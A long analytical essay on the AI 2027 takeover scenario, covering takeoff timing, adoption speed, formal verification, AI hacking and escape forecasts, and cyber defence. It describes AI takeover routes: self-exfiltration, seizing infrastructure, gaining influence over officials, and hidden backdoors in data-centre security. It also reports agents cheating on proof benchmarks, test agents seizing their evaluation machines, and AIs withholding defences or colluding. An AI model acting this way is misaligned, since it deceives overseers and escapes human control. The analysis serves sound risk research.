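Christiano has described a different route, which Häggström (2026) summarizes in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. A group of AI agents takes control of the company that built it and then copies itself to the outside world. Billions of superhuman copies take over internet-based infrastructure and overthrow the US government. One percent of that number would still be tens of millions of copies, but an escape on this scale needs far more chips than Agent-4's plan of staying put.

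### Why the takeover waits until 2030

The AIs in the race ending become superintelligent in December 2027 but wait until mid-2030 to kill nearly everyone. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors did not think much about the exact timing. They put the point of no return at the end of 2027. After that, the AIs lose little by waiting, since humans are very unlikely to take back control. Before they act, the AIs want to be sure that they can run power plants, factories and chip production without human help.

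The date of the takeover therefore depends on how fast the AIs can build, as well as on how fast they become intelligent. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The project expects a fully independent robot economy to double in about a year, and somewhat faster if it can trade with humans. If production doubled every year from the end of 2028, the factories would make about 32 million more robots by mid-2030, compared with about 270 million if it doubled every three months. Replacing human labour throughout the economy by 2030 looks much more plausible at the faster rate.

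If takeoff were five times slower and the length of the building phase didn't change, the takeover would come in mid-2033. A slower building phase would delay the takeover further and leave the AIs dependent on human workers, who could refuse to cooperate. Defenders could use the extra time, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that their defences would improve too.

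Agent-5 could take control with less intelligence than the scenario gives it. In December 2027, it could perhaps stage a coup, but people could probably still shut it down if they tried. Instead, it gains influence through advice and lobbying until most senior officials depend on it. The AI Futures Project notes that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. The takeover therefore depends heavily on people choosing to give AI authority, which they could also do after a slow takeoff.

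Humans could also lose control without going extinct. Lifland thinks there is a less than 50% chance that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, since keeping humans alive would take very little of its resources.

### Would people hand over control so quickly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as AI 2027. They argue that AI changes society only as fast as people and organizations adopt it, and that they adopt it much more slowly than researchers improve it. Companies have to turn models into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to rearrange their work. Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines to get the benefit.

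Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital or an army should not give an AI more authority until the AI has performed well with less, and each failure is a reason to wait. They also distinguish intelligence from power. However intelligent an AI is, its power depends partly on what people let it control, and people can limit its access, audit its work and keep ways to shut it down.

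Much of the takeoff could still happen if this argument is right, because OpenBrain can use its own AI for research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. The argument is a stronger objection to what happens next. Within months of Agent-5's arrival, most senior officials trust its advice, and in 2028 the US military starts taking humans out of its decisions. If those steps took decades, people would have many chances to notice that the AI was working against them.

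AI 2027's best answer is that competition would force people to adopt AI sooner. In the scenario, American and Chinese generals both give AI more control because they believe the other side is about to deploy terrifying new weapons. Lifland expects the same pressure inside governments, where officials who see colleagues getting far more done with AI will want it too. Asking an AI for advice also requires no new buildings, so the electricity comparison is better evidence about factories than about a president's advisers. But an army that handed its weapons over to AI within a year would be taking a risk that armies usually avoid.

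In later replies, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" did not mean unimportant or predictable. They also argued that the number of people who have tried a chatbot is a poor measure of how deeply AI has changed their work. In November 2025, they and several AI 2027 authors published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it reached a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They still disagree about how soon such AI will arrive and how much warning the world will get.

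### Whether the danger survives a slow takeoff

In his Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety held in November 2026, Christiano described a high risk of AI takeover within three years (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By takeover he means AIs pursuing their own goals are in charge and humans can no longer stop them. He put the chance at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes it is lower with realistic policy responses, but still considers it exceptionally high. He presented these figures as personal judgements, not the output of a model.

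His forecast for the next year does involve a fast takeoff. He told Patel that superintelligence had perhaps a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slowed down. He put the risk of takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, the full-speed figures imply at least a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists.

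In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), the board member argued that continued progress at the pace seen since 2018 could produce billions of AIs within four years that outperform the best humans at everything. AI that improves itself could bring them sooner. A takeoff several times slower than AI 2027's could therefore still lead to a similar outcome by the early 2030s.

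Christiano's best reason is that the problem comes from how companies train AI, whatever the speed of takeoff. Training rewards high scores, and models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalizing cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly. In one incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. Christiano argues that the incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. These are observations of existing models, so they are evidence even for someone who rejects every takeoff forecast. They are weaker evidence that the cheating would grow into a successful takeover if developers had years to respond to each incident.

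Lifland also considers slow takeoffs plausible, but finds them less pressing because people could deal with them later. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which his coauthors propose delaying superintelligence until 2040, puts even more weight on speed. It recommends a course of action instead of predicting one. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the US and China had not acted. Axios reported that the plan also forces AI companies to be more transparent and spreads power among more companies and countries.

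In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argued that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the world is not on course to have that time. This is the best reason to think the danger depends on speed. With a decade, researchers could learn how each generation of AI fails before building the next, whereas OpenBrain has to trust a system it has barely tested. Kokotajlo's "slow" is still very fast by ordinary standards, since the plan's economic model has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months.

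The plan depends heavily on politicians. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that America "makes only good choices" in this scenario, while other countries act as they normally would. He describes the plan as a minimum that other proposals should have to beat. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that politicians may never connect AI with rivalry with China. The reader argues that if they did come to see superintelligence as that dangerous, they would probably nationalize the companies.

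AI 2040's extra decade comes with government inspections and an agreement between the two main rivals. A takeoff slowed only by a chip shortage would give safety researchers the same number of years, but companies could keep their results secret and would still have a strong incentive to race.

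## What can and cannot be proved about software

Three positions in the debate about AI takeoff depend on what can be proved about software. Some sceptics expect the work of checking AI-written code to slow AI research. Some safety researchers hope to prove that an advanced AI is safe before anyone runs it. Other people cite a theorem about the halting problem as a reason to think nobody could ever control a superintelligence.

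### Testing, review and proof

Suppose a bank's program moves money between two accounts. It reads both balances, writes back the first minus the transfer amount, and then writes back the second plus that amount. The total of the two balances should stay the same.

A tester runs a bank transfer program on examples. Moving $30 from an account with $100 to one with $50 correctly leaves $70 and $80. A reviewer looks for mistakes in the code. Both can easily miss what happens when someone transfers money from an account to itself. With a $100 balance and a $30 transfer, the program reads $100 twice, writes $70, and then overwrites that with $130, so the customer gains $30. In a bank with 1,000 accounts, a hundred random tests would have only about a 10% chance of including such a transfer.

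Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Here the specification is that, for every pair of accounts and every amount, the total afterwards equals the total before. If the program moves x between two different accounts holding a and b, the new total is (a − x) + (b + x) = a + b. If both are the same account, it ends up with a + x instead of a, so the proof fails and exposes the bug. The programmer can fix this by making the program read the second balance after writing the first. The account then goes from a to a − x and back to a, and the proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to test.

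Programmers write such proofs in languages like Lean, Coq and Isabelle, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before. The checker can be very simple. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites one that is 300 lines long. Anyone who trusts the checker can accept a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, which matters if the author is an AI.

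But a proof guarantees only what the specification requires. A program that does nothing also keeps the bank's total the same. So does one that accepts a transfer of minus $30, which takes money out of the account that was supposed to receive it. The bank needs more specifications to rule these out, and someone has to think of them.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. No program can do this correctly for every program and every input, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s.

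The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program called Halts could always correctly report whether a program will finish or run forever. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, that runs Halts on Contrary itself, loops forever if Halts reports that it will finish, and stops if Halts reports that it will run forever. Halts is wrong in both cases, so a program that is always right cannot exist. The proof doesn't depend on how Halts works, so even a more intelligent programmer could not write such a program.

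Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. If a property depends on a program's behaviour rather than its text, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide in every case whether a given program has it.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program returns the square of any number it receives. To find out whether some program P finishes, a programmer could write a new program that first runs P and then returns the square of its input. The new program computes squares if P finishes and never returns anything if P runs forever. By checking the new program, the checker would therefore solve the halting problem for P, which is impossible in general. The same argument works for other properties.

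Strictly speaking, these theorems are about computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a program without outside input must eventually stop or repeat itself, and in principle a checker could wait to see which. But a million bits of memory have 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number about 300,000 digits long, so the finite limit makes no practical difference.

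### What the theorems leave possible

The theorems show that no single procedure can settle a behavioural question for every program, but it may still be possible to settle it for a particular program, such as the bank's. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that mathematics has the same limit, since no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A useful checker can also return "don't know" and leave the programmer to write clearer code.

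Programmers can choose programs that are easy to prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing software together with its proof. In five cases, an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications for their own versions, but only 201 when they had to use the original code.

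Even a superintelligence could not solve the halting problem or build a perfect bug detector. But it could still write verified software by developing each program along with its proof and discarding any it couldn't prove correct.

Alfonseca and colleagues argued in a 2021 paper that nobody can guarantee a superintelligence is safe, because it could run any program, including ones whose behaviour is undecidable. CSER, a research centre at Cambridge that studies extinction risks, replied that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that a capable AI would have little use for most of them. Fox (2024) also disagreed with Alfonseca and colleagues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finding that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether a machine's traits are decidable.

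The reply is right about the theorem, although today's AI agents constantly write and run new programs, and much of their value comes from that. Their operators could still require a proof with each program, or guarantee that every program halts by stopping it after an hour. The halting problem is therefore a poor reason to think superintelligence is impossible or uncontrollable. As CSER acknowledges, an AI could still be too complicated to predict in practice.

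### What it took to verify a kernel

The best-known piece of verified software is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved that the kernel's code always follows an abstract description of what the kernel should do. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop.

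The kernel had 8,700 lines in the C programming language and 600 lines of assembly code, which controls the processor more directly. The proof took 200,000 lines, more than 20 for each line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimated that the proof would fill 3,500 printed pages.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would take eight person-years, including six for the proof. That total is about twice what they would expect for a similar kernel without any proof.

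Verification found 144 defects in the kernel's C code, in addition to 16 that early use had turned up before verification started in earnest. Most were simple mistakes, such as typing errors or a misread specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Changing verified software can also take a lot of work. Klein and colleagues added one feature that affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke facts that the rest of the proof relied on. By contrast, a new system call that combined existing ones took less than a week of proof work.

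Larger programs might be much harder to verify. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* combines two findings, one of them from seL4, to suggest that proof effort grows with the square of a program's length. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many as seL4. If seL4 takes eight person-years, Linux would take 8 × 4,000², or 128 million. AI 2027's 50,000 superhuman coders, working around the clock at 30 times human speed, would do about 6.6 million person-years of work per year, so verifying Linux would take them almost 20 years. If effort grew only in proportion to length, they would need about two days. The square rule comes from very little data, and engineers could reduce the effort by dividing a system into parts that barely interact. But the calculation shows that a huge AI workforce would not automatically make all software verifiable.

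### Where verified systems still fail

Klein and colleagues assumed, rather than proved, that the compiler, the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel and the hardware worked correctly. Trustworthy Systems has since removed some of these assumptions. According to its *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, the proof now extends to the binary code that the processor runs, system initialization and security properties. Assumptions about the hardware remain, because a theorem about a program cannot stop a faulty chip from running it incorrectly.

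Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined how such assumptions fail. They studied three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers, and found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network and disk | 11 | A duplicated network message overwrote new data with old |
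| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

A search of more than eight months specifically for protocol bugs in three verified research prototypes found none, although similar unverified systems have many. This is good evidence that verification works where people apply it. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the 16 bugs found outside the protocols illustrate how much depends on a few hundred lines at the edges of the verified code.

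A common argument for verification, made in *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, is that a correctness proof rules out attacks that the proof's author never imagined. If a service provably outputs only positive numbers, then no attacker can run arbitrary code inside it, because that code could output zero. The argument is valid only if the proof covers the whole path from input to output. In one of the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, a bug in the connecting code let a client hide a second command inside a request and make the server return wrong values. The code misread the request before it reached the verified part.

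Specifications can be wrong too. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 study that found ten specification bugs in real software libraries, including an Amazon encryption library. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification in their benchmark by hand but missed several errors until AI agents proved that the specifications or the reference code were faulty. AI can therefore help find contradictions in a specification, but it cannot tell from the specification alone that a requirement is missing, such as a bank's ban on negative transfers.

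### How far AI has cut the cost of proof

AI has become very good at proving individual statements about code. On VERINA, a set of 189 short programming tasks, the best single-attempt score in the original 2025 study was 4.9%. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, EasyProver, that settled all 189 by proving or disproving each statement. EasyProver also settled 597 of 600 tasks from a benchmark based on real verification projects, where specialized AI provers had managed at most 3% earlier in the year. It uses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without extra training and can split a hard proof among hundreds of AI agents.

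Ganguly and colleagues then made a harder test from working programs. It includes details that textbook versions leave out, such as numbers that become too large for the computer to store. Given 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. The rate was 84% for statements about unusual inputs, but only 31% for explicit contracts, which state what a program requires and guarantees. Some of the remaining statements may be false, since an AI wrote them and nobody has proved or disproved them.

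Proving whole programs correct is harder than proving separate statements. The benchmark from Ye and colleagues has 43 projects with 2,705 specifications, and agents get 90 minutes for each project. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, met 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. The specifications it failed tended to depend on the same few missing facts about the whole program. Better models have come out since, so the current figure is probably higher.

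Agents also try to cheat. Of the specifications that the best agent left unfinished, the graders rejected 14% because the agent had used a forbidden shortcut. An agent can, for example, weaken the statement it has to prove or add a convenient assumption. Ganguly and colleagues prevent this by fixing the statement in advance and allowing only approved assumptions. A proof checker makes it safe to use an untrusted AI only if someone else controls what the AI has to prove.

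Machine-checked mathematics has advanced just as quickly. EasyProver proved 669 of 672 problems based on the Putnam, a difficult university competition. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), an AI system called Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify prize-winning proofs about the densest way to pack spheres. The seL4 proof is about as long, although lines in different languages are not directly comparable. Gauss started from a human-made plan for the eight-dimensional proof, but worked from the original paper for the 24-dimensional one.

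*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates the cost of using AI to prove the seL4 kernel. The proof has about 70,000 separate goals, or 140,000 counting those from earlier versions. At $12.60 each, the average reported for one AI prover on its benchmarks, they would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. If a person-year costs $200,000, the 11 person-years of proof work specific to seL4 would cost $2.2 million. On these figures, AI in mid-2026 was cheaper than people, but not dramatically. The estimate assumes that seL4's goals are about as hard as the benchmark problems and that the AI succeeds on all of them. If prices keep falling thirteenfold per year, the rate Epoch AI found for AI in general, the $0.9 million would drop to about $70,000 in a year.

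The work also needs fewer specialists. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gave whole theorems to Claude Code, a general programming agent, and let it write complete proofs without human help. The agent outperformed tools built specifically for proving. People still have to decide what the software should do, persuade others to adopt it, and accept any loss of speed. Programmers have been slow to adopt several existing verified programs.

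### Does checking slow AI research?

AI can write code much faster than people can read it. If human review remained 10% of the work of AI research and never got faster, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to 10 times, short of the 25 times that AI 2027 gives for the superhuman AI researcher.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a 2026 study by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against the idea that extra AI-written code soon overwhelms a company's checks. But the study covers only one company and a doubling of output, and the changes that were not reversed could still contain unnoticed bugs.

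Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a larger obstacle later in the development process, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If Amdahl's law explained the whole difference, coding would make up about 36% of the work behind a release, and even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. Review is one possible reason for the gap, but companies also have to decide what to build and work out whether anyone wants it. Downloads did not rise in line with the extra code.

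An AI company's internal research avoids much of that work. Most experimental code never reaches a customer, and researchers often discard it once they have the result. They can also let AI do more of the checking. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used AI to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in a month, more than in the previous 15 months. Galois sells formal verification, so it has an interest in making the threat sound urgent, but the example suggests that AI can speed up checking code as well as writing it.

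Proof could replace some human review. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would prefer the proven code to handwritten code. This could work well for the software that runs experiments. For example, an AI could rewrite a training program to run twice as fast and prove that it still performs the same calculation.

Proof helps much less in judging whether a new training method is good. No theorem determines how well a model will learn from a given set of data, so researchers have to run the experiment. Checking results will therefore slow AI research for longer than checking code will. AI 2027's multipliers already at least roughly account for slow experiments.

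Human review could still slow a takeoff if a company insisted on it for safety. OpenBrain's suspicions about Agent-4, for example, are a good reason to review everything the model writes. But a company in a close race would be tempted to skip the review, so how much it slows a takeoff depends more on the company's choices than on the technology.

### Could anyone prove that an AI is safe?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only way to build AI that people can be sure of controlling. No AI, however intelligent, can prove something false or do what is provably impossible. They propose using AI to discover useful algorithms, turning those into ordinary programs that come with proofs of their safety, and building hardware that runs only such programs. People would keep control of the specifications, and AI would help make them complete.

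The plan's main attraction is that nobody has to trust the AI that writes the programs. It also has some achievable early targets. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro note that it is fairly easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

But they expect the programs it allows to run will generally not be neural networks, because a network's inner workings are too messy to verify. Someone would first have to extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as readable code. Nobody has done this for a leading AI model, and it may be impossible without losing most of what makes the model useful. The plan therefore offers little help with the AIs in AI 2027, all of which are neural networks.

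Andrew Dickson raised a more basic objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, a machine that makes DNA would run only with a proof that its product is safe. That proof would require a precise model of how any DNA sequence affects a human body, and biology has nothing close to that. Dickson also argued that people could not measure the starting conditions accurately enough, and that AI is unlikely to supply the missing models before the danger arrives. Even with a valid proof, people would have to inspect the machine regularly to confirm that nobody had altered it.

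Omohundro has argued in online comments that safety needs formal models at several levels. For example, the maker of a self-driving car would provide computer-checkable certificates covering everything from the car's chips to its effects on society. The example shows how much a full guarantee would require, but it does not resolve Dickson's doubt that accurate models of the higher levels are possible. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who likes formal verification, gave his personal view in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers promoting the method for AI safety claim far too much.

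For a trained model, the most immediate difficulty is that nobody has a formal specification of good behaviour. A language model performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token and always finishes it, so the halting problem is not the obstacle. Engineers could even prove that the arithmetic is correct, but they have no formula for honesty. A rule that the model must never state a falsehood would need a formal definition of truth for every sentence it might write. If a second AI acted as the judge, engineers could only prove that the judge accepts the model's answers, and the model could satisfy it with answers that merely look honest. OpenBrain's training of Agent-4 fails in the same way.

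Engineers can prove more about the ordinary software around a model. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* acknowledges that a superintelligence's task may be impossible to specify concisely, but it gives the example of a shopping agent that must never exceed a spending limit. A small verified program could check every order and block any that exceeds the limit, regardless of the model's goals. Similar programs could control which files an AI can read or which computers it can contact.

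Such limits would make theft and sabotage harder for an AI like Agent-4. They would do little about Agent-5, whose power comes from advising officials. Agent-5 would use only the access people had given it, so it would not have to violate any specification.

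## Whether superintelligence could break into secured systems

An attacker needs only one way into a computer, so proving one program correct does not keep a superintelligence out of the computer running that program. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gave OpenBrain's best AI of December 2027 only a 30% chance of success if it tried to copy itself out of the company's data centres, so the scenario does not assume that every defence would fail.

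### What AI 2027 assumes about attack and defence

Dean measured AI hacking by the length of the tasks an AI can complete. An AI has a hacking horizon of five hours if it completes half of the hacking tasks that take a top team of five professionals five hours. The forecast through 2026 extends a trend in scores on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions. After that, Dean assumed that hacking ability would grow along with AI's ability to speed up research:

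| Date | Progress multiplier | Hacking horizon | Chance of taking over its own computing cluster | Chance of copying itself out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 5 hours | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 24 hours | 3% | 1% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 400 hours | 10% | 4% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200,000 hours | 50% | 30% |

The forecast has the hacking horizon doubling about every 19 days from April to December 2027, when it reaches about a century of full-time work for the team of five. No data on hacking support this part of the forecast. It follows from the assumed takeoff, so a slower takeoff would delay it.

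To turn horizons into chances of escape, Dean asked about ten participants in a security workshop how capable an AI would have to be to get out of a well-defended data centre. Their average answer was a horizon of about 300 days, which Dean treated as roughly 3,000 hours. OpenBrain's AI reaches that level around October 2027, but Dean lowered the odds because OpenBrain's security improves as well. By December, the AI's horizon is more than 60 times what the participants thought necessary, and Dean still gave it only a 30% chance of escaping. The estimate is as high as 30% partly because the AI works inside the data centre. By then it may also write most of the code that protects the data centre, so it could leave itself a hidden way out.

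Dean rated companies' defences on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. A company meets a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping that level's attackers from stealing its model weights within two months. At level 3, the attackers are criminal groups and insiders with up to $1 million to spend. At level 5, they are the most capable governments, which might put $1 billion and 1,000 people into one operation. OpenBrain is at level 3 when China steals Agent-2 and reaches level 5 at the end of 2027 with government help.

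In another workshop, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a government would probably steal a leading US model before 2030. Fifteen disagreed that a government could bring a company to security level 5 within six months, even with a budget of more than $100 billion. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) records similar worries among experts, who thought many AI companies still had security closer to that of a university or a start-up.

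Research secrets are harder to protect than model weights. A month's most valuable ideas might fit in a kilobyte, which an employee can memorize, while the weights fill terabytes. Dean wrote that stealing the secrets takes about a million times less data than stealing the weights, but the figures given, one kilobyte and two terabytes, differ by a factor of two billion.

AI 2027 predicts that defences will improve. In its scenario, the first American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little immediate damage because China has disconnected its main data centre from outside networks. Dean forecast that in December 2027 American attacks would slow Chinese AI research by 40% and Chinese attacks would slow American research by 5%. But Dean tentatively expected both countries to approach "a defense favoured limit" during 2028.

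### Buterin's objection

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepted the scenario's dates for the sake of argument but objected to its ending. He argued that the scenario gives the leading AI vast powers while barely improving everyone else's defences. In the race ending, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet a biological weapon kills nearly everyone in 2030. If the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by then, Buterin wrote, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps.

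He gave rough numbers for disease. Better air quality might cut transmission fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. The defences would not have to be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and could lose it.

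Buterin said such defences could work only if the leading AI does not already control every police force and army, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and has not talked people out of defending themselves. For the last condition, he wants people to have their own AIs, running on their own devices, that warn them of manipulation.

He thinks secured systems will strongly favour defenders in the long run. An attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws, but if software developers have one too, they can run it on every program before release. Some bugs would remain, because human intentions are hard to specify and because companies would rather spend money on new features than on perfecting unimportant programs. Neither reason applies to stopping an attacker from taking control of a machine that keeps someone alive, since that goal is both simple to specify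 and important.

Buterin supported this with a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he took from an AI-generated survey. This is weak evidence, and he acknowledged being more optimistic than most security experts. His better argument relies on the scenario's own assumptions. AI 2027 eventually has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they could not write code without such flaws, they would be far less capable than the scenario assumes. This is a good argument that a superintelligence could write secure code, but not that it would do so for anyone else.

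### Who would build the defences

In the comments on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued that the defences would come from the same AIs that people need protection from. In the race ending, the best AIs have formed an alliance by 2030, and they could fail to invent any defensive technology that threatened their takeover, or supply a poor version of it. Kokotajlo added that the leading companies would have absorbed or beaten their rivals by then. Nobody in that ending learns to make an AI loyal to its user, so Buterin's personal defenders would not exist.

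Tom Davidson replied that people might catch an AI holding back. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI left out a great idea that the experts had, the company would have evidence that it was withholding ideas and could train it to stop. Kokotajlo doubted that this would work, because experts would disagree about which ideas were best and the AI could fund dozens of projects for show while neglecting the few that mattered. He accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI.

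Davidson's test can reveal only omissions that human experts can notice. It would work for defences people already know about, such as air filters and verified software, but it would work poorly for inventions beyond human understanding.

Weakened defences are also easier to detect in software than in medicine, since a proof checker works no matter who wrote the proof. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, expected a superintelligence to exploit bugs in the checker or people's misunderstanding of what the proof showed. Checkers can be short enough to inspect thoroughly, so misunderstanding is the more serious problem. The AIs of 2026 can already write many of these proofs, so defenders don't have to wait for a superintelligence to supply them.

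The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more practical doubt when he asked why nobody had prepared for chatbots encouraging delusions by building an AI to talk people out of them. People tend to build defences after harm has occurred, if at all, and a takeoff of a few months leaves little time for that.

Buterin proposes keeping several AI developers close in capability so that no single AI gets far ahead. Davidson thought defenders could safely be six months behind, because replacing the world's factories and armies takes years. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be too far behind. He would be more hopeful if several US companies were within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expected making one to take more than three months. According to Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects freely available models to stay a year or two behind,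 about as long as the whole takeoff, so they would not help defenders keep up either.

The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out that several untrustworthy AIs might also cooperate against humans. Davidson answered that one of them might do better by informing on the others. The AI Futures Project has since explored a closer race in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind.

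A superintelligence that already had an army could defeat a country even if the country's computers were secure. Kokotajlo's example was France, which might protect its power grid from hacking and still lose to robots built in American and Chinese factories. Buterin's argument is therefore strongest before the AIs control much industry, when hacking is one of the few ways they could gain power by force.

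### Guessing a key

Whether a superintelligence could hack into a system depends on how the system is secured. A cipher scrambles data with a secret key, and a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys per second would take about 10¹³ years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. A million such machines would take about 10 million years.

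A larger workforce hardly helps an attacker guess a cryptographic key, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A million is about 2²⁰, so a defender can offset a millionfold increase in the attacker's machines by making the key 20 bits longer. All the AI chips that AI 2027 forecasts for the end of 2027 could do at most 4 × 10²³ operations per second. If each guess took 1,000 operations, they would need about 27 billion years to try every 128-bit key.

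A smarter AI could do more to break a cipher than a larger number of AIs, because it might find a shortcut that avoids trying every key. People trust the common ciphers because decades of attempts to find such a shortcut have failed, not because anyone has proved that none exists. Those failures are weaker evidence now that AI is solving mathematical problems that people failed to solve for decades.

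Google DeepMind's work on RSA is an example of AI finding such weaknesses. RSA is a widely used system whose security depends on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a large number. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reported that AI agents, guided by human experts, found the weaknesses within weeks. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk.

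Cryptographers had long considered 1024-bit RSA too weak. They rate it as roughly equivalent to an 80-bit key, because factoring is much faster than trying every possibility. A machine making 10¹⁸ guesses per second could try every 80-bit key in two weeks, and a million such machines could do it in about a second. The findings show that AI below superintelligence can help break a system with little safety margin, but they are not evidence that it could break a modern cipher with a 128-bit key.

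An attacker can also look for a mistake in the program that uses the cipher, rather than attack the cipher itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a flaw that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify a bank's website, without guessing any key. The developers have since fixed it.

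### Finding bugs and fixing them

Extra copies help both attackers and defenders find bugs, but defenders have to remove every usable bug because an attacker needs only one. Suppose defenders have a 99% chance of finding each serious bug. If a program starts with 10 such bugs, there is about a 10% chance that at least one survives. With 100 bugs the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. Small programs are therefore much easier to defend than large ones, which is why Buterin emphasizes reducing the amount of code that people have to trust.

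If a defender searches for bugs first, an attacker using the same model will mostly find bugs the defender has already fixed, because copies of a model share blind spots. An attacker with a better model will find some of the bugs the defender missed. In AI 2027, the leading AI threatens everyone else's computers largely because nobody else has a model as good.

Finding a bug doesn't protect users until they install the fix. If developers release ten serious bugs a month, and it takes two weeks to find and fix each one and install the update, an average of about five are open to attack at any given time. Cutting the delay to a day reduces that average to a third of a bug. Catching every bug before release would reduce it to zero, which is the endgame Buterin has in mind.

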